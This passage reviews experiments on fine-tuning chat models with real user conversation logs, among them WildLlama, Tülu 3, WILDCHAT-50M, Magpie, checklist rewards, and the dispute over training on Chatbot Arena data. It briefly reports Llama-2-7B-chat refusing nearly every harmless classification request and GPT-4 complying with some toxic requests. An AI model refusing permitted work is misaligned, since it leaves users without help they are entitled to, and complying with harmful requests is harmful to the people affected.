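The same paper reports a clearer result from a different use of the corpus. Zheng and colleagues wanted a model that could explain why a message was harmful. They took the 1,000 most strongly flagged messages in each of five categories, such as hate and violence, added 1,000 ordinary messages, and had GPT-4 write an explanation for each. They then fine-tuned Vicuna-7B on these and 3,000 ShareGPT conversations, and tested it on 110 hand-labeled messages that OpenAI's moderation filter had missed.

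They scored the results with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed harm and false alarms.

| Model | No example in the prompt | One example in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Vicuna-7B after moderation training | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Adding one example to the prompt improved the original Vicuna half as much as fine-tuning did, so part of the gain from fine-tuning came from learning what the task was. The fine-tuned model's remaining lead of 0.20 is large, though the training and test messages came from the same site. A test of 110 messages is too small to show whether the fine-tuned model matched GPT-4. The result resembles the Berkeley group's finding that imitation works best on a targeted task. Llama-2-7B-chat scored near zero because it refused nearly every request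 to classify a message.

### WildLlama

Zhao and colleagues trained WildLlama on the WildChat conversations from before 16 July 2023. They used Vicuna's code and settings, so their comparison with Vicuna is better controlled than LMSYS's. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) distributes a version of WildLlama that predicts both users' messages and the chatbot's. If the experiment used that version, WildLlama's training also differed from Vicuna's in this respect.

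| Model | MT-Bench, first turn | MT-Bench, second turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildLlama | 6.80 | 5.90 | 6.35 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 6.41 | 6.12 | 6.26 |
| Vicuna-7B | 6.68 | 5.57 | 6.13 |

WildLlama had the highest average of the three but was still 1.59 points behind GPT-3.5. Most of its lead over Vicuna came from the second turn. WildLlama and Vicuna, both trained on conversation logs, scored about a point lower on the second turn than on the first, while Llama-2-chat dropped only 0.29. Training on real conversations with follow-up messages apparently did not improve their handling of follow-ups as much as Meta's training improved Llama-2-chat's.

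WildLlama did best in role-play and coding, and worst in extraction (pulling requested information out of a supplied text). A classifier labeled 62% of a sample of the corpus's English opening requests as help with writing, which fits the role-play result. Only 7% of those requests were about code, so the coding result fits less well. MT-Bench has just ten questions per skill, so either result could easily be due to the choice of questions.

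### How much is 0.2 points on MT-Bench?

WildLlama scores 0.22 points higher than Vicuna on MT-Bench's ten-point scale. MT-Bench averages 160 grades, two for each of its 80 questions, so the difference is about 35 points in total. It could come from scoring one point higher on 35 answers, or five points higher on seven.

The uncertainty depends on how much the difference between the models varies from question to question. If $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, after averaging the two turns, the standard error of the lead is:

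$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{80}}$$

Neither team reports $s$. If it were 2 points, the standard error would be 0.22, as large as the lead, and Vicuna could easily have come out ahead on a different set of 80 questions. For the lead to be significant at the 5% level, $s$ would have to be about 1 point or less. That seems too low for a test with mathematics and coding questions, where a wrong answer may lose most of the marks. The 0.17-point gap between HighQuality-7B and Upvote-7B is even less conclusive.

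The calculation leaves out differences between training runs, and each model in these experiments appears to come from a single run. The two teams' baseline scores for Llama-2-chat, 6.27 and 6.26, are both roundings of 6.265, the average of its scores on the two turns. One team may therefore have reused the other's grades, so the close agreement doesn't show that the scores are precise.

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which presents the 500-request version of Arena-Hard, gives another reason for caution about small differences in MT-Bench scores. MT-Bench's ranking of models has a correlation of 89.9% with Chatbot Arena's, but agreement is only 22.6% on a measure that accounts for uncertainty in the scores. Arena-Hard reaches 90.8% on that measure. The paper promotes a rival test and focuses on leading models, but the same caution applies here.

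### WildLlama against Llama-2-chat

The researchers also had GPT-4 compare the models' answers directly. Zhao, Ren and colleagues, in *(InThe)WildChat*, an earlier version of the WildChat paper, give the full results:

| Comparison | Won | Tied | Lost | Wins among decided comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildLlama against Vicuna | 30.94% | 49.06% | 20.00% | 61% |
| WildLlama against Llama-2-chat | 12.50% | 48.13% | 39.37% | 24% |
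| Vicuna against Llama-2-chat | 10.00% | 44.38% | 45.62% | 18% |

These percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 320, which would fit 160 answers judged in both orders. With that total, WildLlama won 99 comparisons against Vicuna and lost 64. If all the verdicts were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But each question supplied four verdicts, and if those four always agreed, the probability would be about 17%. This is moderate evidence that GPT-4 preferred WildLlama to Vicuna.

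WildLlama's 126–40 loss to Llama-2-chat is a much firmer result, as it would be very unlikely to arise by chance even if the four verdicts on each question always agreed. Yet WildLlama had the higher average score. This can happen because an average reflects the size of each difference, while a win count doesn't. A model that scored one point lower than its rival on four of ten questions and five points higher on one would lose 4–1 but have an average 0.1 points higher. GPT-4 may also have noticed differences when comparing two answers side by side that it missed when grading them separately. In the paper that introduced MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues warned that separate grading can miss subtle differences.

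Zhao and colleagues suggest that Llama-2-chat won because Meta had also trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which WildLlama and Vicuna lacked. This is plausible but untested, since Meta's fine-tuning data also differed.

Llama-2-chat also had an advantage in safety, which MT-Bench doesn't measure. LMSYS collected 50 conversations in which users tried to talk a model into breaking its safety rules. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged Vicuna-13B v1.5's answers in 66% of these conversations, GPT-3.5-Turbo's in 34%, and Llama-2-13B-chat's in 16%. Vicuna had therefore only partly copied ChatGPT's safety behavior.

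### Did WildLlama need so much data?

On the size of their corpus, Zhao and colleagues write that it is "worth questioning whether this abundance is always necessary", citing *LIMA*, which used only 1,000 examples. They defend the corpus because it covers what real users do. The earlier version of their paper adds that this includes difficult cases such as toxic messages, which could help a chatbot cope with a wider range of people.

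They didn't train on smaller samples of WildChat, so their experiment can't settle the question. They also don't say how many conversations they trained WildLlama on. The earlier version counts 652,139 conversations up to 9 November 2023. If these arrived at an even rate, about 300,000 would predate the July cut-off. LMSYS's ShareGPT collection held 125,000. WildLlama's small lead over Vicuna could therefore come from more data, although the ShareGPT runs give little reason to think that more data raises MT-Bench scores.

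The WildChat paper's claims became more modest between versions. The earlier version says that fine-tuning on the raw corpus "outperforms state-of-the-art open-source chatbots", while the published one says that it produces a strong chatbot. Even the published claim describes a gain over a 2023 base model. A newer assistant that already answers better than GPT-3.5 would have much less to learn from the same answers.

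### Why the value of real requests remains unknown

HighQuality-7B, Upvote-7B, WildLlama and Vicuna all learned from real users' requests, so comparing them can show which collection of logs worked better, but not whether real requests work better than invented ones. Llama-2-chat can't serve as the control because Meta's answers and training methods also differed.

In the WildChat paper, Zhao and colleagues ran one test that left out the chatbot's answers. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 7B on users' opening messages from different datasets, then measured how well each copy predicted messages from the others. Lower numbers in the table mean better prediction.

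| Trained on requests from | Tested on Alpaca | Tested on ShareGPT | Tested on WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (invented by a model) | 2.24 | 11.11 | 10.87 |
| ShareGPT | 3.12 | 5.23 | 7.61 |
| WildChat | 3.28 | 5.91 | 5.18 |

The models trained on real requests predicted Alpaca's invented ones fairly well, but the model trained on Alpaca predicted real requests very poorly. Language explains some of this, since Alpaca is entirely in English and nearly half of WildChat isn't. It can't explain much of the result for ShareGPT, which is over 90% English. Alpaca is also a smaller dataset with much shorter requests, averaging about 20 tokens, compared with 94 in ShareGPT.

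The test suggests that Alpaca's requests cover only a narrow part of what people ask chatbots. Training on broader requests might improve a model's answers, but predicting users' requests is a different skill from answering them.

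## Keeping the real requests and replacing the answers

The answers in a conversation log go out of date faster than the requests. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote most of WildChat's answers, and free models have long since surpassed it, but people still ask for help with letters, essays and broken code much as they did in 2023. Training on the logged answers, as was done for WildLlama, became less attractive as better models appeared, so developers began to keep the requests and have a newer model answer them.

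Researchers who regenerate the answers can also have one model answer both real and invented requests, the control that the Llama 2 experiments lacked. They can isolate the effect of the answers by having several models answer the same requests.

Replacing the answers works less well after the first turn. In the invented exchange about capitals, the user's second message corrects a wrong answer. If a newer model's replacement answer names Brasília, the student model is trained on a conversation in which the user corrects a mistake that is no longer there. Trainers can avoid this by using only opening messages, but then the student isn't trained on follow-ups.

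### What Tülu 3 lost without WildChat

Tülu 3 is a family of assistants that Ai2 built from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. Ai2's researchers generally kept an existing answer if a person or a leading model had written it, and otherwise had GPT-4o write a new one. They took 100,000 conversations from the GPT-4 part of WildChat and kept the logged answers. They left out ShareGPT because its users had not agreed to have their conversations used for training.

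*Tülu 3* (2024) reports what happened when the researchers removed WildChat from the mix of 939,344 examples and fine-tuned the 8B model again.

| Benchmark | Full mix | Without WildChat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | 12.4 | 7.5 | −4.9 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 70.1 | −2.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 67.9 | 65.6 | −2.3 |
| DROP (questions about a passage) | 61.3 | 59.3 | −2.0 |
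| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 45.2 | −1.6 |
| MMLU | 62.1 | 61.0 | −1.1 |
| HumanEval | 86.2 | 85.3 | −0.9 |
| HumanEval+ (stricter checks) | 81.4 | 80.7 | −0.7 |
| PopQA (short factual questions) | 29.3 | 28.9 | −0.4 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 75.8 | −0.4 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 31.5 | 31.8 | +0.3 |
| Safety (average of six tests) | 93.1 | 95.2 | +2.1 |
| *Average* | 60.1 | 58.9 | −1.2 |

The AlpacaEval score changed most, losing 40% of its value and accounting for about a third of the drop in the average. Scores for knowledge, mathematics and coding hardly changed. Safety improved, possibly because WildChat contains many toxic requests and GPT-4 had complied with some of them, though the researchers didn't test this.

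The drop in the average is probably not due to chance. Five runs on the full mix with different random seeds each averaged between 59.8 and 60.1. The ablation uses the best of those five as its reference, so the loss against a typical run is closer to 0.9 points than 1.2. There are no figures for how much each benchmark varies between seeds, so a change of 0.4 on one of them may be noise. For the 70B model, three seeds gave averages from 70.0 to 72.6, a spread wide enough to hide an effect of this size.

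The researchers also tried removing about 285,000 examples whose requests GPT-4o had invented while taking on different personas. IFEval then fell by 19.2 points, seven times as much as when they removed WildChat, while AlpacaEval rose slightly to 13.5. About 30,000 of those requests used the same types of constraint as IFEval, such as a required number of paragraphs, so they were direct training for that test. WildChat helped more with general chat than the persona examples did.

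The ablation can't show how much of WildChat's contribution came from real requests. Removing the dataset took away the requests and GPT-4's answers together, and also shrank the training mix by a tenth. In a separate test, the average score rose as the researchers used more of the mix, so removing any 100,000 examples might have lowered it.

Preference training raised AlpacaEval scores far more than the WildChat data had, taking the 8B model from 12.4 to 33.5. It used requests from WildChat and other sources, with new answers from Tülu 3 and other models.

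Ai2 used more of WildChat in its next major open recipe, Olmo 3. According to the breakdown in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), the fine-tuning data includes 302,406 WildChat examples out of about 2.1 million, and the preference data includes 30,248 out of about 150,000. That suggests Ai2 still found the corpus useful, but it doesn't show how much the data improved the model. Comparing Olmo 3 with Olmo 2 wouldn't show this either, because *Olmo 3* (2025) attributes the base models' better results in science, mathematics and code largely to a greater emphasis on such material earlier in training.

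### Different teachers for the same requests

In *WILDCHAT-50M*, Feuer and Hegde (2025) kept the users' messages from WildChat and had more than 50 open models answer them, which took about 10,000 GPU-hours. They then fine-tuned copies of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, each on 250,000 conversations with answers from one model (the teacher). The scores below are percentages except for MT-Bench, and the AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled.

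| Teacher | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | IFEval | MMLU-Pro | BIG-Bench Hard | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 41.0 | 6.86 | 37 | 30 | 48 | 6 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini (52B) | 25.1 | 6.05 | 26 | 29 | 47 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.9 | 6.23 | 34 | 31 | 47 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.1 | 6.26 | 38 | 33 | 46 | 4 |
| Qwen2 7B | 17.3 | 6.03 | 29 | 30 | 49 | 3 |
| Command R+ (104B) | 13.4 | 6.05 | 28 | 32 | 49 | 4 |

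Changing the teacher changed AlpacaEval scores by up to 27.6 points, but MMLU-Pro scores by only 4 and MATH scores by 3. IFEval scores varied by 12 points, well outside the margin of error of about 4 points on each score. IFEval is scored by checking answers rather than by a judge, so a good choice of teacher improved a capability as well as the judge's ratings. Larger teachers were not reliably better. Command R+, the largest of the six, produced the lowest AlpacaEval score, and the 8B Llama was as good a teacher for IFEval as the 72B Qwen.

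Four of these teachers also appear in a run with 500,000 conversations. Doubling the data raised IFEval scores by 2 to 4 points for each teacher and changed MMLU-Pro scores by at most a point.

The base model mattered much more for knowledge and mathematics, as the Berkeley researchers would have predicted. When Feuer and Hegde trained the base version of Qwen2 7B on answers from its own chat version, it scored 42 on MMLU-Pro and 19 on MATH. The base Llama trained on answers from the same teacher scored 30 and 3.

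The best student's results also show that a single benchmark can be misleading. The Llama trained on Qwen2.5 72B's answers beat Meta's own chat version, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on AlpacaEval (41.0 against 30.8), but scored lower on IFEval (37 against 42), MMLU-Pro (30 against 38), MATH (6 against 12) and even MT-Bench (6.86 against 7.20).

Formatting may explain part of the AlpacaEval lead, since the length correction doesn't adjust for it. Over 80 MT-Bench turns, Qwen2.5 72B used bold type 741 times and its student 808 times, while Llama 3.3 70B used it 406 times and its student 331 times. Qwen's student also wrote nearly five times as many third-level headings as Llama's. The two students' answers differed in length by only about 6%.

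The students didn't inherit accuracy as easily. On five of the 80 turns, the judge ranked Llama 3.3 70B above Qwen's student but ranked Llama's student below Qwen's. In four of those five, the judge gave factual accuracy as a key reason for the low score. This sample is very small, but it fits Feuer and Hegde's conclusion that students readily inherit a teacher's thoroughness, clarity and tone, but inherit knowledge or mathematics only from data chosen for that purpose.

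### A smaller mix than Tülu 3's

Feuer and Hegde used the best teacher, Qwen2.5 72B, to build a training mix called Re-Wild. It contains 246,750 WildChat conversations with Qwen's answers, 99,800 MMLU training questions and 20,000 algebra problems from Tülu 3. That makes 366,550 examples, 39% as many as Tülu 3's mix has. Llama 3.1 8B averaged higher over nine benchmarks when trained on Re-Wild than with Tülu 3's fine-tuning, and its clearest advantages were in chat and instruction following.

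The smaller sample count is less impressive than it sounds because about 38% of Tülu 3's examples are for coding, safety or languages other than English, which the nine benchmarks barely test. The MMLU questions may also have helped Re-Wild on multiple-choice tests, as they had helped Llama 2 7B on MMLU itself.

Re-Wild's success also doesn't show that real requests are better than invented ones. Feuer and Hegde kept the requests and changed the teacher, but they didn't have Qwen answer an equally large set of invented requests. Training on those answers might have worked just as well.

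### Invented requests against real ones

*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple way to generate user requests. A chat model normally receives a marker that opens the user's turn, then the user's message. If it receives only the marker, it writes a plausible user message itself. The researchers fed each generated message back to the same model to get an answer. They used Llama 3 8B Instruct to make the Magpie-Air dataset and the 70B version to make Magpie-Pro.

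They then fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3 8B on these and other public datasets. The Magpie rows use filtered data, and the filters favored long answers.

| Training data | Requests | Teacher | Conversations | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | real | ChatGPT | 112,000 | 9.7 | 6.5 | 66.0 | 48.7 |
| WildChat | real | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 652,000 | 14.6 | 8.7 | 66.0 | 48.8 |
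| Evol Instruct | invented | ChatGPT | 143,000 | 8.5 | 5.1 | 65.6 | 42.9 |
| UltraChat | invented | ChatGPT | 208,000 | 8.3 | 3.6 | 65.2 | 50.6 |
| Magpie-Air | invented | Llama 3 8B | 300,000 | 22.7 | 14.9 | 64.5 | 52.2 |
| Magpie-Pro | invented | Llama 3 70B | 300,000 | 25.1 | 18.9 | 64.3 | 47.9 |

Magpie won easily on both tests scored by a judge. On the tests scored against known answers, the datasets were nearly level, though both Magpie models were slightly behind on MMLU. Xu and colleagues conclude that their data is of higher quality, but they didn't hold the teacher model constant, so the advantage could come from Llama 3's answers rather than from the invented requests.

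ShareGPT, Evol Instruct and UltraChat make a fairer comparison because the researchers list ChatGPT as the teacher for all three. ShareGPT, which has real requests, led by 1.2 to 1.4 points on AlpacaEval, roughly the margin of error. Its lead was clearer when the judge compared the models with Llama 3 8B Instruct instead of GPT-4 Turbo. ShareGPT then scored 27.3%, UltraChat 24.0% and Evol Instruct 20.2%. The amount of text doesn't explain ShareGPT's lead over UltraChat, which contains more, but a better teacher might, because GPT-4 wrote some of ShareGPT's answers. On seven tests that score whether answers are correct, ShareGPT averaged 61.7, below Evol Instruct at 62.0 and UltraChat at 62.7.

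Some invented requests make much better training data than others. Xu and colleagues also used Llama 3 8B Instruct with an older method, Self-Instruct, which expands a small set of human-written examples. A model trained on 100,000 of these conversations scored 7.2 on AlpacaEval, while one trained on 300,000 unfiltered Magpie-Air conversations scored 22.0. The Magpie-Air set was three times as large, but both sets came from the same teacher model, so the requests probably explain much of the gap.

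Magpie's requests may not be entirely independent of real ones either. Xu and colleagues suggest that a chat model retains some memory of the requests in its training data. If so, Magpie partly recovers Meta's private mix of training requests, which may include some that people wrote.

*Tülu 3* includes an independent evaluation of Magpie. An 8B Magpie model scored 49.0 on AlpacaEval, ahead of the final Tülu 3 8B model at 34.5, but it trailed Tülu on IFEval (38.8 to 82.4) and MATH (5.1 to 43.7). Ai2's researchers warn that many of the lowest scores come from models not following the required answer format, so the MATH score may understate the Magpie model's math ability.

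### Dividing a gain between requests and answers

The Tülu 3 ablation shows what it would take to separate the two contributions. Suppose that Ai2 had trained one more model, replacing the 100,000 WildChat conversations with 100,000 invented requests and GPT-4's answers to them. If that model scored $s$ on AlpacaEval, WildChat's 4.9 points would divide as follows:

$$12.4-7.5=\underbrace{(12.4-s)}_{\text{real requests}}+\underbrace{(s-7.5)}_{\text{GPT-4's answers and more data}}$$

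If $s$ were 11.0, real requests would account for 1.4 points, and GPT-4's answers and the extra data would together account for 3.5. The published ablation does not include such a model, so only the total is known.

A model trained on unfiltered Magpie-Air scored 22.0 on AlpacaEval, 7.4 points above the 14.6 scored by one trained on WildChat with its logged answers. Separating the effect of the requests from that of the answers requires a third model, trained on WildChat's requests with a small Llama's answers. In another study, Feuer and Hegde trained nearly that model, using Llama 3.1 8B as the teacher, and it scored 21.1. On these figures, better answers account for 6.5 points of Magpie's lead and invented requests for only 0.9.

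However, the two studies scored AlpacaEval differently. Feuer and Hegde used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and got 30.8 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which scored only 24.2 in Ai2's evaluation. Reducing the 21.1 by the same proportion gives about 16.6. Better answers would then account for only 2.0 points and the invented requests for 5.4, which would make invented requests considerably better than real ones for this test. This correction is crude, but it reverses the result. Settling the question would require training all three models from the same base and scoring them with the same judge.

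### The same requests with different training signals

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares methods that use the same requests but different training signals. The researchers started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an assistant that Alibaba had already fine-tuned, and 130,000 requests from WildChat. For most of the methods, they had the assistant write two answers to each request, used automatic feedback to choose the better one, and trained on the pairs with DPO.

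In their own method, a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, first writes a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each request, using answers of varying quality from smaller models to find out what can go wrong. It then scores the assistant's two answers on each item from 0 to 100, averaging 25 attempts. A program checks anything that can be verified exactly, such as whether a given word appears. The answer with the higher weighted average of item scores is treated as the better one. The researchers keep only the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one item.

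They compared this with two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and with two simpler ways of using the 72B model as a judge. In one, called UltraFeedback, the judge rated every answer on the same four qualities, including truthfulness and helpfulness. In the other, it gave a single overall score. They also tried simply imitating the 72B model's answers.

IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench all test whether an answer obeys specific constraints, but InFoBench and much of FollowBench use a model to check them. The table shows the average of IFEval's four measures and, for FollowBench, the share of individual constraints met. Arena-Hard scores are corrected for style and AlpacaEval scores for length.

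| Training signal | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting assistant) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Imitation of the 72B model | 69.8 | 73.5 | 81.4 | 29.2 | 33.3 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.4 | 82.0 | 79.4 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 81.2 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 74.6 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 47.9 | 38.7 |
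| Single overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

Only checklists improved all five scores. They worked best on the three tests of constraints, but Skywork did better on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, so the claim in the paper's title doesn't hold for general chat. The 1.3-point gain on IFEval is small, and the researchers mention moderate variation between their trained models on that test.

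Having the same judge answer more specific checklist questions, instead of giving a single overall score, raised the InFoBench result by 8.0 points. For a request to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish, the judge gave overall scores of 100 to both a correct translation and a garbled mixture of languages. When a checklist item asked for an accurate and complete translation, it gave them about 95 and 0, respectively.

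Checklists predicted preferences less accurately than the reward models. On the hard chat questions in RewardBench, a test of how well a judge picks the preferred answer, checklists scored 80.7 and the Skywork reward model scored 89.9. On safety questions, the scores were 71.4 and 93.0. Grading all the answers with checklists took about four days on eight high-end GPUs. Using five attempts per item instead of 25 cut the time by more than half and kept much of the benefit.

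Training the assistant to imitate a 72B model's answers made it worse on every test, even though the requests were real and the 72B model was ten times larger. The same model helped when it judged answers with checklists instead of writing them. Alibaba's fine-tuning had probably already taught the assistant more than these answers could, and imitation undid some of that training. A result from Feuer and Hegde fits this explanation. They trained the base version of Qwen2 7B on Qwen2.5 72B's answers to WildChat requests, and it scored 34 on IFEval, while Alibaba's chat version of Qwen2 7B scored 42.

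Fine-tuning on WildChat improved the base version of Qwen2.5-7B at following constraints, raising its IFEval average from 38.7 to 43.1 and its FollowBench score from 56.8 to 68.4. But its style-controlled Arena-Hard score fell from 24.1 to 8.8.

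## Chatbot Arena data and scores on Arena-style tests

Training on WildChat didn't improve Qwen2.5-7B's score on Arena-Hard. A model trained on Chatbot Arena conversations should have an advantage on that test, because its requests came from the same site. In 2025, researchers led by a team at the AI company Cohere measured this advantage and concluded that companies could use Arena data to overfit to the leaderboard. Chatbot Arena's organizers (first known as LMSYS, later as LMArena and Arena) disputed the evidence.

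### How votes become scores

From the votes, the organizers estimate a strength, $\beta$, for every model. They adjust all the strengths together until the Bradley–Terry formula's predictions fit the actual votes as closely as possible, so beating a strong model raises a score more than beating a weak one. The published score is the same strength on a more readable scale:

$$\text{Arena score} = 1000 + \frac{400}{\ln 10}\,\beta$$

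A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a model's score has a standard error of about 6 points after 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents. A model's rank depends on how many others score higher by more than the margin of error, so several models can share a rank.

### Replacing other training data with Arena data

In the Cohere-led study, Singh, Nan and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter base model that Cohere uses for its Command assistants. Each copy trained for 1,300 steps on batches of 128 examples, or about 166,000 examples. Examples from Arena battles made up 0%, 30% and 70% of the three copies' training data, respectively. The rest came from Cohere's private collection of instruction-following, multilingual, mathematics and coding data. Because the total was fixed, each Arena example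 replaced one from that collection.

The researchers then used GPT-4o to compare each model's answers to the 500 Arena-Hard requests with those from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They also tested the models on MMLU.

| Share of Arena data | Arena examples (approximate) | Arena-Hard win rate | Relative gain | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 23.5% | | 66.5% |
| 30% | 50,000 | 42.7% | 81.7% | 64.4% |
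| 70% | 116,000 | 49.9% | 112.3% | 65.9% |

The study's best-known figure, a gain of up to 112%, compares win rates of 49.9% and 23.5% against Llama. The increase of 26.4 percentage points took the model from clearly worse than Llama to level with it. Relative gains depend heavily on the opponent. If the first model had started with a 60% win rate against a weaker opponent, winning every comparison would have been a gain of only 67%.

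That rise is far too large to be explained by the particular choice of 500 test requests. Nearly three quarters of it came from the first 50,000 or so Arena examples. The researchers call their estimate conservative because they didn't tune the training settings and suspect that some companies have five to ten times as much Arena data. But raising the Arena share from 30% to 70%, which more than doubled the amount of Arena data, added only 7.2 points, so a company with a million examples might not gain much more.

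MMLU scores changed little. The 30% model lost 2.1 points, or nearly 300 questions, which is more than the choice of questions would normally explain. But if Arena data had damaged the model's knowledge, the 70% model should have lost even more, and it lost only 0.6 points. The researchers trained one model per mixture, so the dip may be ordinary variation between training runs.

### Whose answers did the models learn from?

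The Arena part of the training data consisted of "samples from Arena battles". The researchers don't report which models wrote the answers, or whether they kept only the winning answer from each battle. Their collection included 43,729 private battles, all involving Cohere's models, and a public set of about 106,000 battles between many companies' models. The training answers could therefore have come mostly from Cohere's models or from a wide mix that included much stronger ones.

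This gap is serious because changing the teacher model can produce a gain of this size even when the requests stay the same, as Feuer and Hegde's WildChat experiment showed on AlpacaEval. Xu and colleagues also got higher Arena-Hard scores by training on invented requests with Llama 3's answers than by training on WildChat.

The votes might have helped pick out good answers, if the researchers used them, but LMSYS's Upvote-7B had not clearly benefited from votes.

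The researchers also didn't compare Arena requests with other requests answered by the same model, so the result doesn't show why these Arena conversations were better preparation for Arena-Hard than Cohere's other data.

### Can repeated requests explain the gain?

The simplest kind of overfitting would be learning the answers to particular test questions. Chatbot Arena users do repeat each other's requests. Among 197,217 single-turn conversations that the site sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025, removing duplicates within each month cut the number of requests by 20.1% on average, and by 26.5% in March 2025.

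Repeats across months matter more for a developer who trains on last month's data and competes on this month's. Of the requests from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Including near-duplicates raises the figure to 9%. The researchers identified these by converting each request to a list of numbers that represents its meaning and looking for very similar lists.

These percentages are large enough to give a developer a small advantage on the live site. If a model that normally wins half its battles had already learned winning answers to 9% of the requests, its win rate would rise to 54.5%, a gain of about 31 points on the Arena scale. The true advantage is presumably smaller, since having seen a request doesn't guarantee a win, and rivals may have seen it too.

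Repetition on this scale can't account for the Arena-Hard result. For memorized requests to raise the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, the model would have needed a sure win on about 35% of the test:

$$x + (1-x)\times 0.235 = 0.499 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x \approx 0.35$$

That is about four times the rate of repetition between December and January. An overlap of a third seems unlikely, although the training data may have overlapped with Arena-Hard more than one month's requests do with the next month's. The training data and Arena-Hard came from the same site, and the researchers don't describe searching the training data for the 500 test requests.

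### What flat MMLU scores can't show

The researchers define overfitting as doing well on familiar inputs while getting worse on unfamiliar ones. They conclude from the MMLU scores that the gains from Arena data are highly specific and don't generalize. The scores do show that the data didn't improve performance on everything, but they can't establish how specific the gains were.

The Cohere model's MMLU score would probably have changed little whether the model had become better at open-ended requests from all kinds of users, or only at the mixture of topics that Arena's visitors like, or had copied a style that GPT-4o rewards. In Feuer and Hegde's experiment, too, large differences on AlpacaEval came with similar MMLU-Pro scores.

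The style explanation is especially worth considering because the test used a model as judge and the researchers don't mention correcting the win rates for length or formatting. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that such judges' preferences don't correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge or instruction following.

The researchers could have used more informative tests. If the Arena-trained models had also improved on WildBench, whose requests come from WildChat's users, that would have suggested a fairly general gain. If their win rates had fallen back when both answers had the same length and formatting, most of the gain would have seemed to come from style. IFEval could have shown whether the models followed instructions better. The researchers could also have tested mathematics, coding and languages other than English, since the Arena examples had displaced training examples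 in all three. A loss there would have been stronger evidence of overfitting than a small change on MMLU.

### The organizers' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the 112% gain was measured on Arena-Hard, not on Chatbot Arena itself. Arena-Hard uses a model to judge answers to a fixed set of 500 requests, while the Chatbot Arena leaderboard uses human votes on answers to new requests.

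This objection is correct. The study's abstract does report the gain as one on Arena-Hard, but Cohere's summary for a general audience cites the same experiment to support the claim that Arena data can significantly improve a model's ranking. The experiment also used only English requests, whereas about 43.5% of requests on the live site were in other languages by January 2025.

The organizers are in an awkward position, though, because they published Arena-Hard themselves as a cheap substitute for human votes. The researchers chose it partly for its reported 98.6% correlation with the live rankings. That correlation means that models which do well on one tend to do well on the other, but training aimed at one may not raise both by the same amount. Similarly, memorizing vocabulary may raise a student's score on a vocabulary test that used to predict reading ability well, without improving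 the student's reading.

LMArena also disputed how unequal access to the data was, saying that open models accounted for 40.9% of the leaderboard's battles, not the 8.8% it attributed to the study. In the study's current version, the researchers estimate that open-weight models received 29.7% of the data and fully open-source ones 8.9%. That adds up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree on the total but disagree about what distribution would be fair. OpenAI and Google each received around a fifth of all the data, and a company that tests several private variants at once collects more.

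The abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, as published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, still concludes that data access and other practices "result in overfitting to Arena-specific dynamics". In their conference slides, Singh and colleagues use the heading "overfitting risk" for the same finding. The weaker wording fits the experiment better, because the experiment shows that a developer with Arena data can gain a large advantage on an Arena-like test, but not that any company's leaderboard position came from such an advantage.

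### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo (2025), in *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, argues that both sides missed the distinction between training on the test set and training on the test task. A model trained on the test set has seen the actual test questions, so its score no longer shows how it would do on new ones. Training on the test task means practicing on the same kind of question, which can be a legitimate way to improve a model. He asks why models shouldn't be trained on as much preference data as possible if the goal is to produce answers that people prefer.

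A ranking is still unfair if some companies can train on more Arena data than others. Dominguez-Olmedo doubts that limiting each company's future access would fix this, because companies that already have large collections would keep them. He proposes releasing all Arena data instead. Every company could then train on the same Arena data, and any extra preference data that a rich company collected would help it less.

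Much Arena data is already public, but developers can't train on all of it. LMArena (2025) reports releasing 1.5 million prompts for research, which probably include the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The Cohere-led researchers assembled about 2 million public battle records, but around 90% of them contained only the models' names, the winner, and tags for language and topic. A full release would therefore add a lot of training data. It would also let every developer train on requests that later visitors will repeat, so developers would be training partly on the test set as well as on the test task.

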